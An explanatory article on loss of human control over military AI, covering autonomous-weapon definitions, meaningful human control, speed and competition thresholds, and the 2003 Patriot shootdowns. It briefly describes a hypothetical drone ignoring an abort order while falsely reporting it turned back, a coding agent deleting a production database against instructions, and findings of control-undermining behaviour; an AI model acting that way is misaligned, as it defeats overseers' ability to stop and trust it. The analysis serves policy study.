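# Loss of control over military AI: the threshold warning and what experts mean by it

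## What losing control of a weapon can mean

Loss of control over military AI is the danger that armed forces will come to depend on weapons, or software that guides weapons, whose behaviour the people responsible can no longer predict, direct, limit or stop. Diplomats, humanitarian organisations and AI researchers have warned of it. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that promotes the law of war, urged governments to set limits "before these weapons proliferated beyond control". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats their appeal to the states that discuss such weapons in Geneva.

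People who warn about "loss of control" mean different things by it. AI researchers mostly use the phrase for a future in which AI systems escape human direction entirely. American defence officials have used it for an enemy hijacking a weapon. Humanitarian lawyers tend to worry about a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will hit. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another, so it helps to distinguish these meanings before treating any incident as evidence.

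### Weapons that select targets, and software that proposes them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The main institutions largely agree on this core definition. The US Department of Defense (DoD) directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version said "human operator", but the change probably matters little because the new text defines an operator as a person.

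The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a weapon that, once a person switches it on, uses sensors to measure things like heat, shape, speed or weight. It fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Anything that fits the profile the user has chosen can set the weapon off, so the user cannot know in advance exactly who or what will do so, or when.

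An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. A landmine qualifies because its pressure plate is a sensor and its target profile is a weight. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, though the American directive does not apply to them. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or assessments, which a person then approves or rejects. It might rank buildings by how likely they are to hold a command post, but it does not release a weapon. The ICRC excludes such tools from its definition of an autonomous weapon and deals with them separately. The distinction is clear on paper, but how much it matters in practice depends on what the person does before approving a proposal.

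### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated.

A landmine operates with a human out of the loop, because the soldier who laid it may be a hundred kilometres away or dead when it explodes. A ship's close-in defensive gun, which finds and shoots at incoming missiles, normally has a human on the loop, a crew member who can cancel or suspend the firing.

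An AI-guided drone can operate in any of the three positions, and the difference between them may be only a software setting and a standing order. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, made by the American arms company Anduril. Anduril markets the drone with an operator on the loop, since it can run the whole mission unaided. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call once the drone has found a possible target, which puts a human in the loop. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous munition, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator.

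Governments therefore have to decide whether to classify a weapon as autonomous by what it can do or by how an army uses it. Just Security argues that both matter, and describes the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one. But on 4 September 2026, the chair of the Geneva expert group told delegates that the group's working characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The Altius would seem to count as autonomous by that test, even with an operator approving every shot.

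It is also hard to say when a person has "selected" a target. The Geneva chair distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a category, such as tanks, from which the machine picks individual objects. Just Security applies the same idea to a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and a drone finds one alone behind a barn. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether a human selected that tank.

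A larger weakness of the shorthand is that it describes a person's position but not whether the person can do anything useful there. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes this point about systems that operate at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities, where having a supervisor present guarantees little. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* is mainly about cars, but it also lists what hampers an operator in a military "kill chain": partial information, very little time, and biases that the display itself can induce. People also tend to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

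### The parts of control

Control over a weapon is better understood as a set of abilities than as a single one. People need to foresee what the weapon will do, set its limits beforehand, supervise it, stop it, and answer for the result. They exercise several of these abilities hours before an attack or long after it.

The ICRC puts most weight on foresight. Since the user doesn't pick individual targets, a commander has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. Nobody can do that unless very few things can vary. Software that keeps learning after activation makes this judgment impossible, and so may a large swarm whose members together behave in ways no one designed. The ICRC says that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or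 explain amounts to blind firing.

A commander who cannot foresee everything a weapon will do can still restrict the type of target, the area and the duration. The DoD requires that a weapon complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended and, if it cannot, break off or ask the operator for further input. To supervise the weapon, a trained operator needs a readable display and accurate feedback about the system's status. Stopping it requires a working link, a known procedure and enough time to use both. The ICRC insists that people judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement, which they cannot hand to a machine process.

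The three weapons do very differently on these counts. The drone in the table is one that hunts vehicles without a radio link.

| Part of control | Landmine | Ship's defensive gun | Drone without a radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing | The blast, but not the victim | Good: it fires at incoming missiles | Poor on a road with mixed traffic |
| Setting limits | Location, fences, warning signs | Type of target, sector, hours of use | Target profile, area, flight time |
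| Supervising | None | A crew member at a console | None |
| Stopping | Someone clears it, or it disarms itself | Possible, within seconds | Only a built-in timer or self-destruct |
| Answering | Whoever ordered it laid, if anyone kept records | Operator and commander | Whoever launched it, if they understood it |

The gun gives its operator only seconds to intervene, but few people worry about it because it shoots at a narrow class of objects in a place where civilians are usually absent. These strong limits make up for the weak supervision. Mines that armies have scattered across farmland lack such limits. The time a supervisor has to intervene is therefore a poor measure of control by itself.

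The meaning of losing control also depends on who loses it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writers on the subject never define what people would be losing. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that it exists at different levels and for different people. A drone crew can lose control of its aircraft while the brigade's operation goes ahead as planned. More worryingly, every crew can keep control of its weapons while the government ends up in a war it did not want. Chin and colleagues add that disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, without any machine gaining it.

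### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, where the mere presence of a human seemed inadequate. The principle is that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observed that policymakers and engineers had adopted the principle without a detailed theory of what it meant. They worried, among other things, about a "responsibility gap", in which no one can fairly answer for a death because no one controlled what the machine did. They built their theory on work about free will, particularly the idea of "guidance control", and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

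They call the first condition tracking. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians and diagnostic software, quotes their requirement that the system be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with ordinary engineering, where control is a causal link between an operator's hand and a machine. Tracking requires the machine's behaviour to change when the reasons change. A landmine fails completely because its pressure plate registers only weight, even though a child's approach is an overwhelming reason not to explode. A weapon that reliably held fire when civilians entered the area would do much better, even with no one at the controls, and might do better than one steered by a soldier with a joystick and a frozen video picture.

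The other condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions be "traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of" at least one human being who designed it or works with it. Signing an order is not enough. If the commander does not understand how the target profile works, and the engineer who does understand it has no idea that the army uses it on a road full of refugees, then neither knows enough to answer for the strike.

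Tracking leaves open whose reasons count. In a hospital, the doctor, the patient and the administration may disagree, but they share a purpose. In war, a commander's reason to hit a convoy quickly conflicts with a villager's reason to be left alone, and a machine might act fully in line with the commander's reasons without accounting for the villager's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a system should track the morally relevant reasons, but someone still has to decide which reasons those are and write them into a profile before launch.

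### Three definitions of losing control

Most definitions of loss of control were developed in AI policy, somewhat apart from the debate about weapons. The best known comes from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by an international panel of experts. Its 2025 wording, quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, covers scenarios where general-purpose AI is running "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This bar is so high that a gun that shoots down a friendly aircraft but stops firing when the crew cuts the power does not meet it, however many people died. The definition also applies only to general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, so it excludes mines and any other weapon whose software does one narrow job.

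The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar, under which loss of control means that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues argue that by this standard loss of control may already be happening, and they cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The wording would also fit problems that drone crews face. But the code is about models, and a weapon also involves sensors, explosives, a radio link and a chain of command. And because the code defines loss of control as losing an ability, an officer who could reject any target on the screen but never does has not lost control under it.

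In American defence usage, "loss of control" can mean that someone else takes over the weapon. The 2012 version of the DoD directive called for designs that minimise failures leading to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", as when an enemy hijacks a drone. The phrase does not cover a weapon that goes wrong in its owner's hands, for which the directive uses a separate term, "unintended engagement". The 2023 revision refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Usage varies even within defence. Stix and colleagues found official documents that apply "loss of control" to stolen information, mishaps in air combat and interference with command networks.

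The gap between these vocabularies appears in the literature on AI risk. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the damage. One of the 12 was about large-scale war. They also sort such events by severity and persistence. Their mildest class, "deviation", covers harm below roughly 1.4 billion dollars that people can contain fairly easily. The deaths of a few aircrew or bus passengers would probably count as deviation, though that label would seem strange to the army and the families concerned. None of the three definitions clearly covers an unintended war started partly by weapons that worked as instructed.

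### Four ways to lose control

Military cases are easier to compare when sorted by cause. In a technical failure, the system or its interaction with its operators does not work as intended. The 2012 directive's list of causes, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, includes human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, cyber attacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. An enemy takeover also counts as a technical failure, since the owner's defences have failed.

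Delegated authority means that people have passed a decision to a machine, either openly, by fielding a weapon that selects its own targets, or gradually, as human approval becomes a formality. The machine may still work properly. Strategic instability means that states are pushed towards war or escalation that none of them intended. It arises from interactions between armed forces and need not involve a defect in any one of them. The ICRC touches on it when it mentions the danger of conflict escalation and of unforeseen interactions between opposing sides' weapons.

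The remaining kind of loss of control is the one AI researchers usually have in mind, and it can be active or passive. In an active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that defeat or oppose human oversight. In a passive loss, people stop exercising control because they rely on the system or because competition presses them to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control. Passive loss is close to delegated authority, and when competition drives it, it also feeds strategic instability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually more often than all at once, which would make it hard to say when it happened. There is less evidence for active loss. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that current systems do use limited control-undermining abilities in certain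 scenarios, but it distinguishes this from evidence that they could cause a full loss of control.

### One bus, several explanations

Suppose a drone strikes a bus behind the front line late one afternoon and kills fourteen civilians. The opposing army had used the bus to move soldiers that morning. The ICRC's working paper uses a similar bus as an example of an object that loses its military status before the weapon arrives.

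Investigators might find that the drone's image recognition mistook the bus for an armoured carrier in low sun, or that the operator saw the mistake but jamming blocked the order to abort. Either would be a technical failure, with remedies in engineering and training, such as tests in realistic conditions, a more reliable link to the operator, and a rule that the drone turns back when the link fails. If the enemy had fed the drone false coordinates, the remedies would also include better protection against intrusion.

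A drone can also attack the wrong target while working perfectly. Suppose a commander launches it at noon to attack any large vehicle on a stretch of road that troops had been using, and it hits a bus. Better recognition would not have prevented this, because the fault lay in what the commander delegated. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, whose status is unlikely to change between launch and attack. Suppose instead that a decision-support system proposed the bus based on that morning's footage, and a tired officer working through a long list approved it in a few seconds. The officer effectively delegated the decision to the system, without anyone ordering that delegation. The remedies are fewer targets per officer, a screen that shows the age of the evidence, and superiors who accept an officer's refusal to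 approve a target.

A strategic explanation starts with events before the strike. Suppose the two armies had agreed to a ceasefire, but each had shortened its approval procedure for fear that the other would strike first. One side's software classified some traffic on the road as preparation for an attack, and that side hit the bus. The other side's software then classified the strike as the start of an offensive and recommended an immediate reply. Every officer may have followed procedure. Neither army can fix this alone, because whichever slows down first is exposed. The remedies therefore require both armies to cooperate, through measures such as hotlines, agreed waiting periods and mutual limits on what may trigger a response.

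Finally, the log might show that the drone's software received the operator's order to abort, interpreted it correctly and continued towards its objective, perhaps while reporting that it had turned back. This would be an active loss of control. A better radio would not help, and neither would a stop command that runs through the same software. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting what an AI system can access and what it may do without permission. For a drone, that could mean a cut-off circuit that the software cannot access.

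All these events look alike to a witness at the scene. Distinguishing them requires records that only the attacking army holds: the target profile, the command log, and the number of seconds between a proposal and its approval.

The kinds also overlap, and one can cause another. Jamming breaks radio links, so designers respond to a technical problem by delegating authority to drones, letting them finish an attack alone. When the enemy does the same, both sides have less time in which someone could call a halt. Just Security describes weapons that show the early steps of this sequence. The V2U can operate where radio control is impossible, and in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the target groups, but the drones could continue after losing the pilot's signal. Technical failure and delegation can also occur together, as when a screen shows a wrong label and an officer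 trusts it too much. An army that corrects only the label leaves the officer's habit of overtrusting the screen unchanged.

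## The claim that military AI has a point past which it cannot be controlled

People who make the threshold claim think that past some point of speed, complexity or dependence, nobody will be able to control military AI, however carefully armies train or governments legislate. This would be worse than losing control of one drone, because an army can find out what went wrong and do better with the next. Versions of the claim have circulated for at least twenty-five years, and their predictions are quite different.

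### Warnings from 2001 to 2026

Thomas Adams (2001), a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, made an early version of the claim in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in *Parameters*, the US Army War College quarterly. He borrowed the term "human space" for the battlefield that people can perceive with their own senses, and argued that war had begun to move beyond it. Radar crews were already firing at green shapes on a screen, and the Navy's Phalanx gun could find, evaluate and shoot at targets by itself. He forecast that weapons would become so fast, small and numerous that humans could not direct the resulting battle, according to an Aviation Week article reposted on a pilots' forum by I. M. Esperto (2001). He blamed automated information systems above all. He thought the difference between a machine that assists in an attack decision and one that makes it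 "is a matter of programming".

Adams made a forecast about human ability but gave no speed or number. He insisted that the systems were already under development. To illustrate the trend toward uncrewed systems, he cited a US Senate committee that in 2000 wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to run without a crew within fifteen years. The army came nowhere near that goal, which is a reason to distrust the dates predicted in this debate, though perhaps not the trend itself.

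Elsa Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, reported a similar idea from China. Some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat. They expected commanders to stop taking part in each combat decision but keep ultimate authority, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which is a milder change than the word "singularity" suggests. Machines would do most of the fighting while people planned, administered and commanded.

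Kania cautioned that the PLA had no agreed theory of any of this. Its enthusiasm came more from the game of Go than from war. Chinese strategists took the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol as evidence that machines could help with command. The American counterpart of the singularity is "hyperwar", which *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes as a kind of war in which humans make almost none of the decisions in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

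In a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the UN and the ICRC, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they defined as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Crossing this line is different from losing control, because a state could cross it with a weapon that it fully controls. For example, a sentry gun that shoots anyone who enters a fenced strip would cross it the first time it fired at a person, even if a guard could stop the gun by turning a key. A swarm of anti-ship missiles that nobody can recall might never cross it, because the missiles target ships.

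The appeal also describes a race towards autonomy that is "already well underway" and a widening gap between the technology and the law. Its closest phrase to a threshold, "proliferated beyond control", refers to how widely the weapons spread. Guterres and Spoljaric named no level of speed or complexity at which control fails. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) pointed out that they did not ask for a blanket ban and that the two organisations had not confirmed any use of such weapons in battle. According to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC wanted to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that behave unpredictably. The ban on unpredictable weapons is based on a technical property, but each weapon would be judged separately.

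The warnings of autumn 2026 sounded more technical. In October, Iain Overton (2026), in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, wrote for the charity Action on Armed Violence about weapons that people may soon be unable to understand or control. In November, after a conference in Geneva had failed to agree on treaty negotiations, The News International published *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (2026). The headline went further than its source. The article quotes the ICRC's Cordula Droege as saying only that without regulation it will be "much more difficult to put the genie back in the bottle", and she was talking about regulating a whole class of weapons. Two days later Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". This demand would make little sense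 if she thought control had already been lost.

These warnings treat at least four different thresholds as one. People might lose control because events move too fast, because nobody understands the system well enough to predict it, because forces can no longer fight without it, or because governments have permitted something they used to forbid.

### Speed

The speed threshold is the only one that fits in a formula. A person can prevent a harm only if

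time to notice + time to decide + time for the order to take effect < time to harm

where the time to harm runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment when nobody can prevent the damage any more.

A missile defence battery in automatic mode might mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. In this example, all the times are illustrative assumptions. The battery launches an interceptor 10 seconds after the wrong label appears on the screen, and the interceptor reaches the aircraft 15 seconds later, so the time to harm is 25 seconds. An officer needs 6 seconds to notice the label and 12 to decide that it is wrong, and an abort command takes 2 more to destroy the interceptor in flight. The total is 20 seconds, so the aircraft survives. If the officer first spends 10 seconds calling headquarters, the total rises to 30 and the command comes too late.

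A slow surveillance drone gives its operator far more time to correct an error. Suppose one flying at 100 kilometres an hour strays towards a hostile border ten kilometres away, which it will reach in six minutes. The operator is watching several drones, so it takes 60 seconds to notice the error, 120 to decide what to do and 20 to turn the drone round.

If the enemy jams the radio, the battery's crew can still forbid a launch, because a cable connects their console to the launcher, but they can no longer reach an interceptor in flight. Their last chance to intervene comes at ten seconds instead of 25. The drone's operator has no cable, so jamming cuts off contact with the drone.

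| Case | Notice | Decide | Order takes effect | Total | Time to harm | Can a person prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, radio working | 6 s | 12 s | 2 s | 20 s | 25 s | Yes, with 5 s to spare |
| Battery, radio cut | 6 s | 12 s | 2 s | 20 s | 10 s | No |
| Drone, radio working | 60 s | 120 s | 20 s | 200 s | 360 s | Yes, with 160 s to spare |
| Drone, radio cut | 60 s | 120 s | Never | No limit | 360 s | No |

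The drone's slowness doesn't help if the link fails, but its owners can easily program it to turn back after a minute without a signal, when it has covered less than two of the ten kilometres. The battery has no such harmless default, because if it holds fire whenever the link fails, an enemy can jam the link and then send a real missile.

The condition can also fail when nothing moves fast. If a system proposes a target every ten seconds and an officer needs twenty to check each one, 180 proposals are waiting after an hour, and the next one will wait an hour. In their series of essays on military AI, US Army War College professors Hill and Gerras (2024) quote Israeli intelligence officers who used Lavender, a system that reportedly proposed bombing targets in Gaza. One officer spent 20 seconds on each target, and another described 36,000 more waiting. Even at 20 seconds each, that list would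 take one person 200 hours. The pressure came from the length of the list, which the army could have shortened.

An army could measure how close it is to losing control by feeding false tracks to crews during exercises, without warning, and recording how often they stop the shot in time. Control is lost abruptly in a single engagement, when the crew has too little time to intervene, but gradually across a whole force, as missiles get faster and crews have too little time for more of their tasks. An army can't slow down the other side's missiles, but it can reverse some of the loss with better sensors, which give earlier warning, and with interceptors that accept an abort command, which give the crew fifteen more seconds in the example above.

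Navies crossed the speed threshold for some tasks long ago, without any general loss of control. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) trace weapons that need no guidance after launch back to the sound-seeking torpedoes of the Second World War. They also report that dozens of countries defend their ships with fully autonomous guns.

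### Complexity, dependence and permission

A system crosses the complexity threshold when the people responsible for it can no longer predict what it will do. Testers could measure this by asking trained operators what the system will do in unfamiliar situations and scoring their answers. They could also compare its failure rate in tests with its failure rate in the field.

Outside inspectors have a harder job. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument that reveals harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand, but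 Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence all experts would accept.

*From Reliability to Fit* takes up an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that problems of control can worsen as AI improves. Operators who only watch a display stop paying attention and are prone to automation bias. Some writers expect commanders to eventually carry out machine strategies that work but that nobody can understand. An article in Military Strategy Magazine questions whether this will happen in the near term, and refers to experiments at the Army War College. But its argument concerns a particular generation of language models, so it may not apply to later ones.

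Understanding of a military AI system usually declines gradually, but a software update or a move to unfamiliar terrain can suddenly remove much of it. The army can reverse the loss as long as it has kept the earlier version or can limit the new one to a task simple enough for its behavior to be predictable.

Dependence means that a force cannot fight without the system. Its commanders can still switch the system off, but only by accepting defeat. To measure dependence, an army could switch the system off halfway through an exercise and see how much of the job the staff can still do and how long they take to recover. It could also count the people who still know the manual method.

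This change is slow and easy to miss, because the skills disappear while everything still works. *From Reliability to Fit* warns that they may be too difficult to regain by the time someone needs them. The change can be reversed, but that takes years of training, which may not be possible in wartime. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* blames a loss of national resilience on decades of automating for speed, but insists that this loss is "not fated but a choice". That seems right for a country with enough soldiers. But Hill and Gerras observe that Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations and may want AI to fill roles they will not have people for, in which case going back would be much harder.

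Permission differs from the other three because it concerns what governments allow. Anyone can check it by reading the laws and orders, or by counting the fielded weapons whose target profile is a person. A single order can change the formal rule abruptly, but in practice officers may cross the line gradually. Johnson (2022) expects the boundary between machine analysis and human judgement to blur along a continuum, which would make it hard to say which approval was the last real one.

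A government can withdraw permission in a day, but it cannot undo the deaths, and its rivals may continue to follow the precedent. Scholars disagree about how much prohibitions achieve. Hill and Gerras think that moral objections have a "dismal record" of stopping the development of terrible weapons, and that governments do better at regulating weapons that have already spread. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans development as well as use, and argues that fear of catastrophe can build support for such rules. The Soviet Union secretly broke that convention on a large scale, so the example gives some support to both sides.

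### The competition argument

Even if every threshold is avoidable, states may cross them because they fear each other. A human check takes time, so a force without one has an advantage over an otherwise equal force that keeps it. Neither side can be sure that the other still has its check, so each may remove its own for fear of being slower. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, who said as Secretary of the US Air Force, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kritski and Almeida see the same fear in Washington and Beijing, each of which worries that restraint would favour the other. Once both sides have removed their human checks, their automated forces might also escalate a crisis faster than leaders can follow.

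The argument depends on how much a state gains by being the only one to remove the human check. Suppose, using invented scores, that two rivals each score 3 if both keep the check and 1 if both remove it. If only one removes it, that state scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each state then scores higher by removing the check, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1 although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone does not solve.

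But the score for removing the check while the rival keeps its own might be only 2, because unchecked weapons shoot down some of their owner's aircraft and frighten its allies. If the rival keeps its check with probability *p*, keeping the check has an expected score of 3*p*, and removing it has 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Keeping it is better whenever *p* is above one half. In this version, mutual restraint is stable as long as each side is reasonably confident that the other will keep its check. That confidence is hard to create, since the human check may be a software setting that no satellite can photograph.

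Hill and Gerras write that "simple game theory" suggests Russia and China will feel compelled to develop what they call empowered military AI, meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. They seem to have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. They want the United States to lead in developing these systems.

Hill and Gerras also doubt the assumption they see in American policy that humans with AI will outperform either alone. They think that human approval will become a bottleneck in high-intensity war, and that officers will improvise ways around it. An officer might approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains, accept whatever the machine proposes, or quietly change the settings so that fewer decisions reach a person. In their view, this leaves at best an "illusion" of human control, in which the machine makes the decisions and nobody admits it.

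This is a convincing description of overloaded officers, and the Lavender interviews support it. The step from there to giving the machine more authority is less convincing. An army whose officers are approving targets in bundles could instead propose fewer targets or add officers. Hill and Gerras reply, in effect, that this will not be possible in a high-intensity war. They are probably right about missile defence, but probably wrong about a list of buildings to strike.

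They also cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems with closely linked parts produce accidents as a matter of course. They use his argument to show that human improvisation is dangerous in such systems. But it applies equally to a system without people, which would also have less slack for catching errors.

Hill and Gerras propose a test in which empowered AI would have to beat the best human experts in demanding simulated battles. If it keeps failing after decades of honest effort, they say, the sceptics were right. The test would measure how well the AI fights but not whether anyone could stop it, so a system could pass while crossing every threshold above. Hill and Gerras also want arms control alongside development, mainly to keep systems without safety controls from spreading, but they expect it to fail to prevent development itself.

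### Replies to the competition argument

One reply is that commanders do not want weapons they cannot direct. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that the department would not let technology usurp military judgement. Such public assurances are easy to give, and Kania's evidence about the PLA is more interesting because it concerns habits. Chinese commanders centralise authority and sometimes bypass several ranks to direct a single unit. Kania thought that leaders with these habits might be reluctant to risk losing control by delegating to AI. The Communist Party has also shown little tolerance for unpredictable software. The Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they called the Party corrupt and incompetent.

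Kania also saw that the same habits can have the opposite effect, because a leadership that distrusts its subordinates may find machines attractive as a way to bypass them. Hill and Gerras make this a main part of their case, since an authoritarian government has reason to fear its own army, and an autonomous weapon would not take part in a coup. Commanders' reluctance therefore lowers the score above for lone removal, perhaps by a lot in some armies and hardly at all in others.

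It probably also slows things down. Maas and colleagues list organisational and cultural barriers that every new military technology meets, and note that well-publicised failures can reduce an army's interest. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, noted that analysts had predicted the end of the human soldier before, and called the predictions exaggerated. But past false alarms are weak evidence about AI in 2026, because the earlier machines could do much less.

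Another reply is that machines will take over more decisions, but that this is not bad. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, lists precision among the potential advantages of autonomy, along with speed, reach and lethality. Hill and Gerras go further and suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a human with an AI adviser. They cite an experiment by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If officers react to targets in the same way, a machine's recommendation could make them more callous, though the experiment did not test decisions about killing.

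Precision is also a separate issue from control. A weapon can reliably hit the selected target whether or not a person chose that target or could have stopped the strike. Greater precision doesn't guarantee less harm overall, either. If a system halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but lets an army carry out five times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises to two and a half times what it was.

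The best reply is that people can set limits before launch. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Phalanx, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and Harpy-type loitering munitions can all select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, but only "under defined conditions". Someone chose those conditions in advance, with time to think. The speed condition leaves out this kind of control because it covers only what people can do once something has started to go wrong.

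Most of the competition argument also doesn't apply to limits of this kind. A rule that a gun may fire only at objects approaching above a certain speed, within a certain sector, doesn't slow the gun's response, so a faster enemy is no reason to drop it. But competition can widen the limits. A narrow target profile misses some real targets, and an army that is losing will want a broader profile, a larger area and a longer flight time. At sea, it may be able to keep strict limits even then. On a road that soldiers and refugees share, limits strict enough to protect the refugees might leave few targets the weapon could attack.

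Preset limits also depend on people leaving them alone. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to improvise, including by changing the setting that determines which choices the AI handles without a person. A crew that can loosen its own limits during a battle has strong reasons to do so, and those reasons are strongest when nobody has time to check the result. An army that relies on such limits would have to give the authority to change them to an officer outside the crew who is not facing the same backlog.

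## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot's designers had decided years earlier what counted as a target, and they defined one category so broadly that it could include friendly aircraft. This happened even though preset limits ought to suit a weapon that fires at fast objects in the sky. The software applied criteria that people had written, so these were fairly simple technical failures. Two governments investigated them.

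### What the Patriot automates and what its crew decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its software tracks objects in the sky and labels each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, described its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. The crew can still abort a missile in flight.

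Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer ran the battle with almost no human input, which was reasonable in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were under guidance not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War they had to engage Iraqi Scuds, and ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step. The Army went on relying on automatic mode afterwards. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all or nothing, so operators have few chances to influence an engagement.

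In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged it a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, stopping eight and probably the ninth. They were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

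The task force also found that the largely automatic procedures, which would suit a heavy missile attack, suited Iraq poorly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles engaged. When friendly sorties outnumber missiles by this much, even very accurate software will often be wrong when it reports a missile. Suppose it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile. It will report nine real missiles and about ten false ones, so a crew that believes every report will be wrong more than half the time.

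### The loss of the Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 23.48 on 22 March (02.48 on 23 March local time), it had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew instantly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

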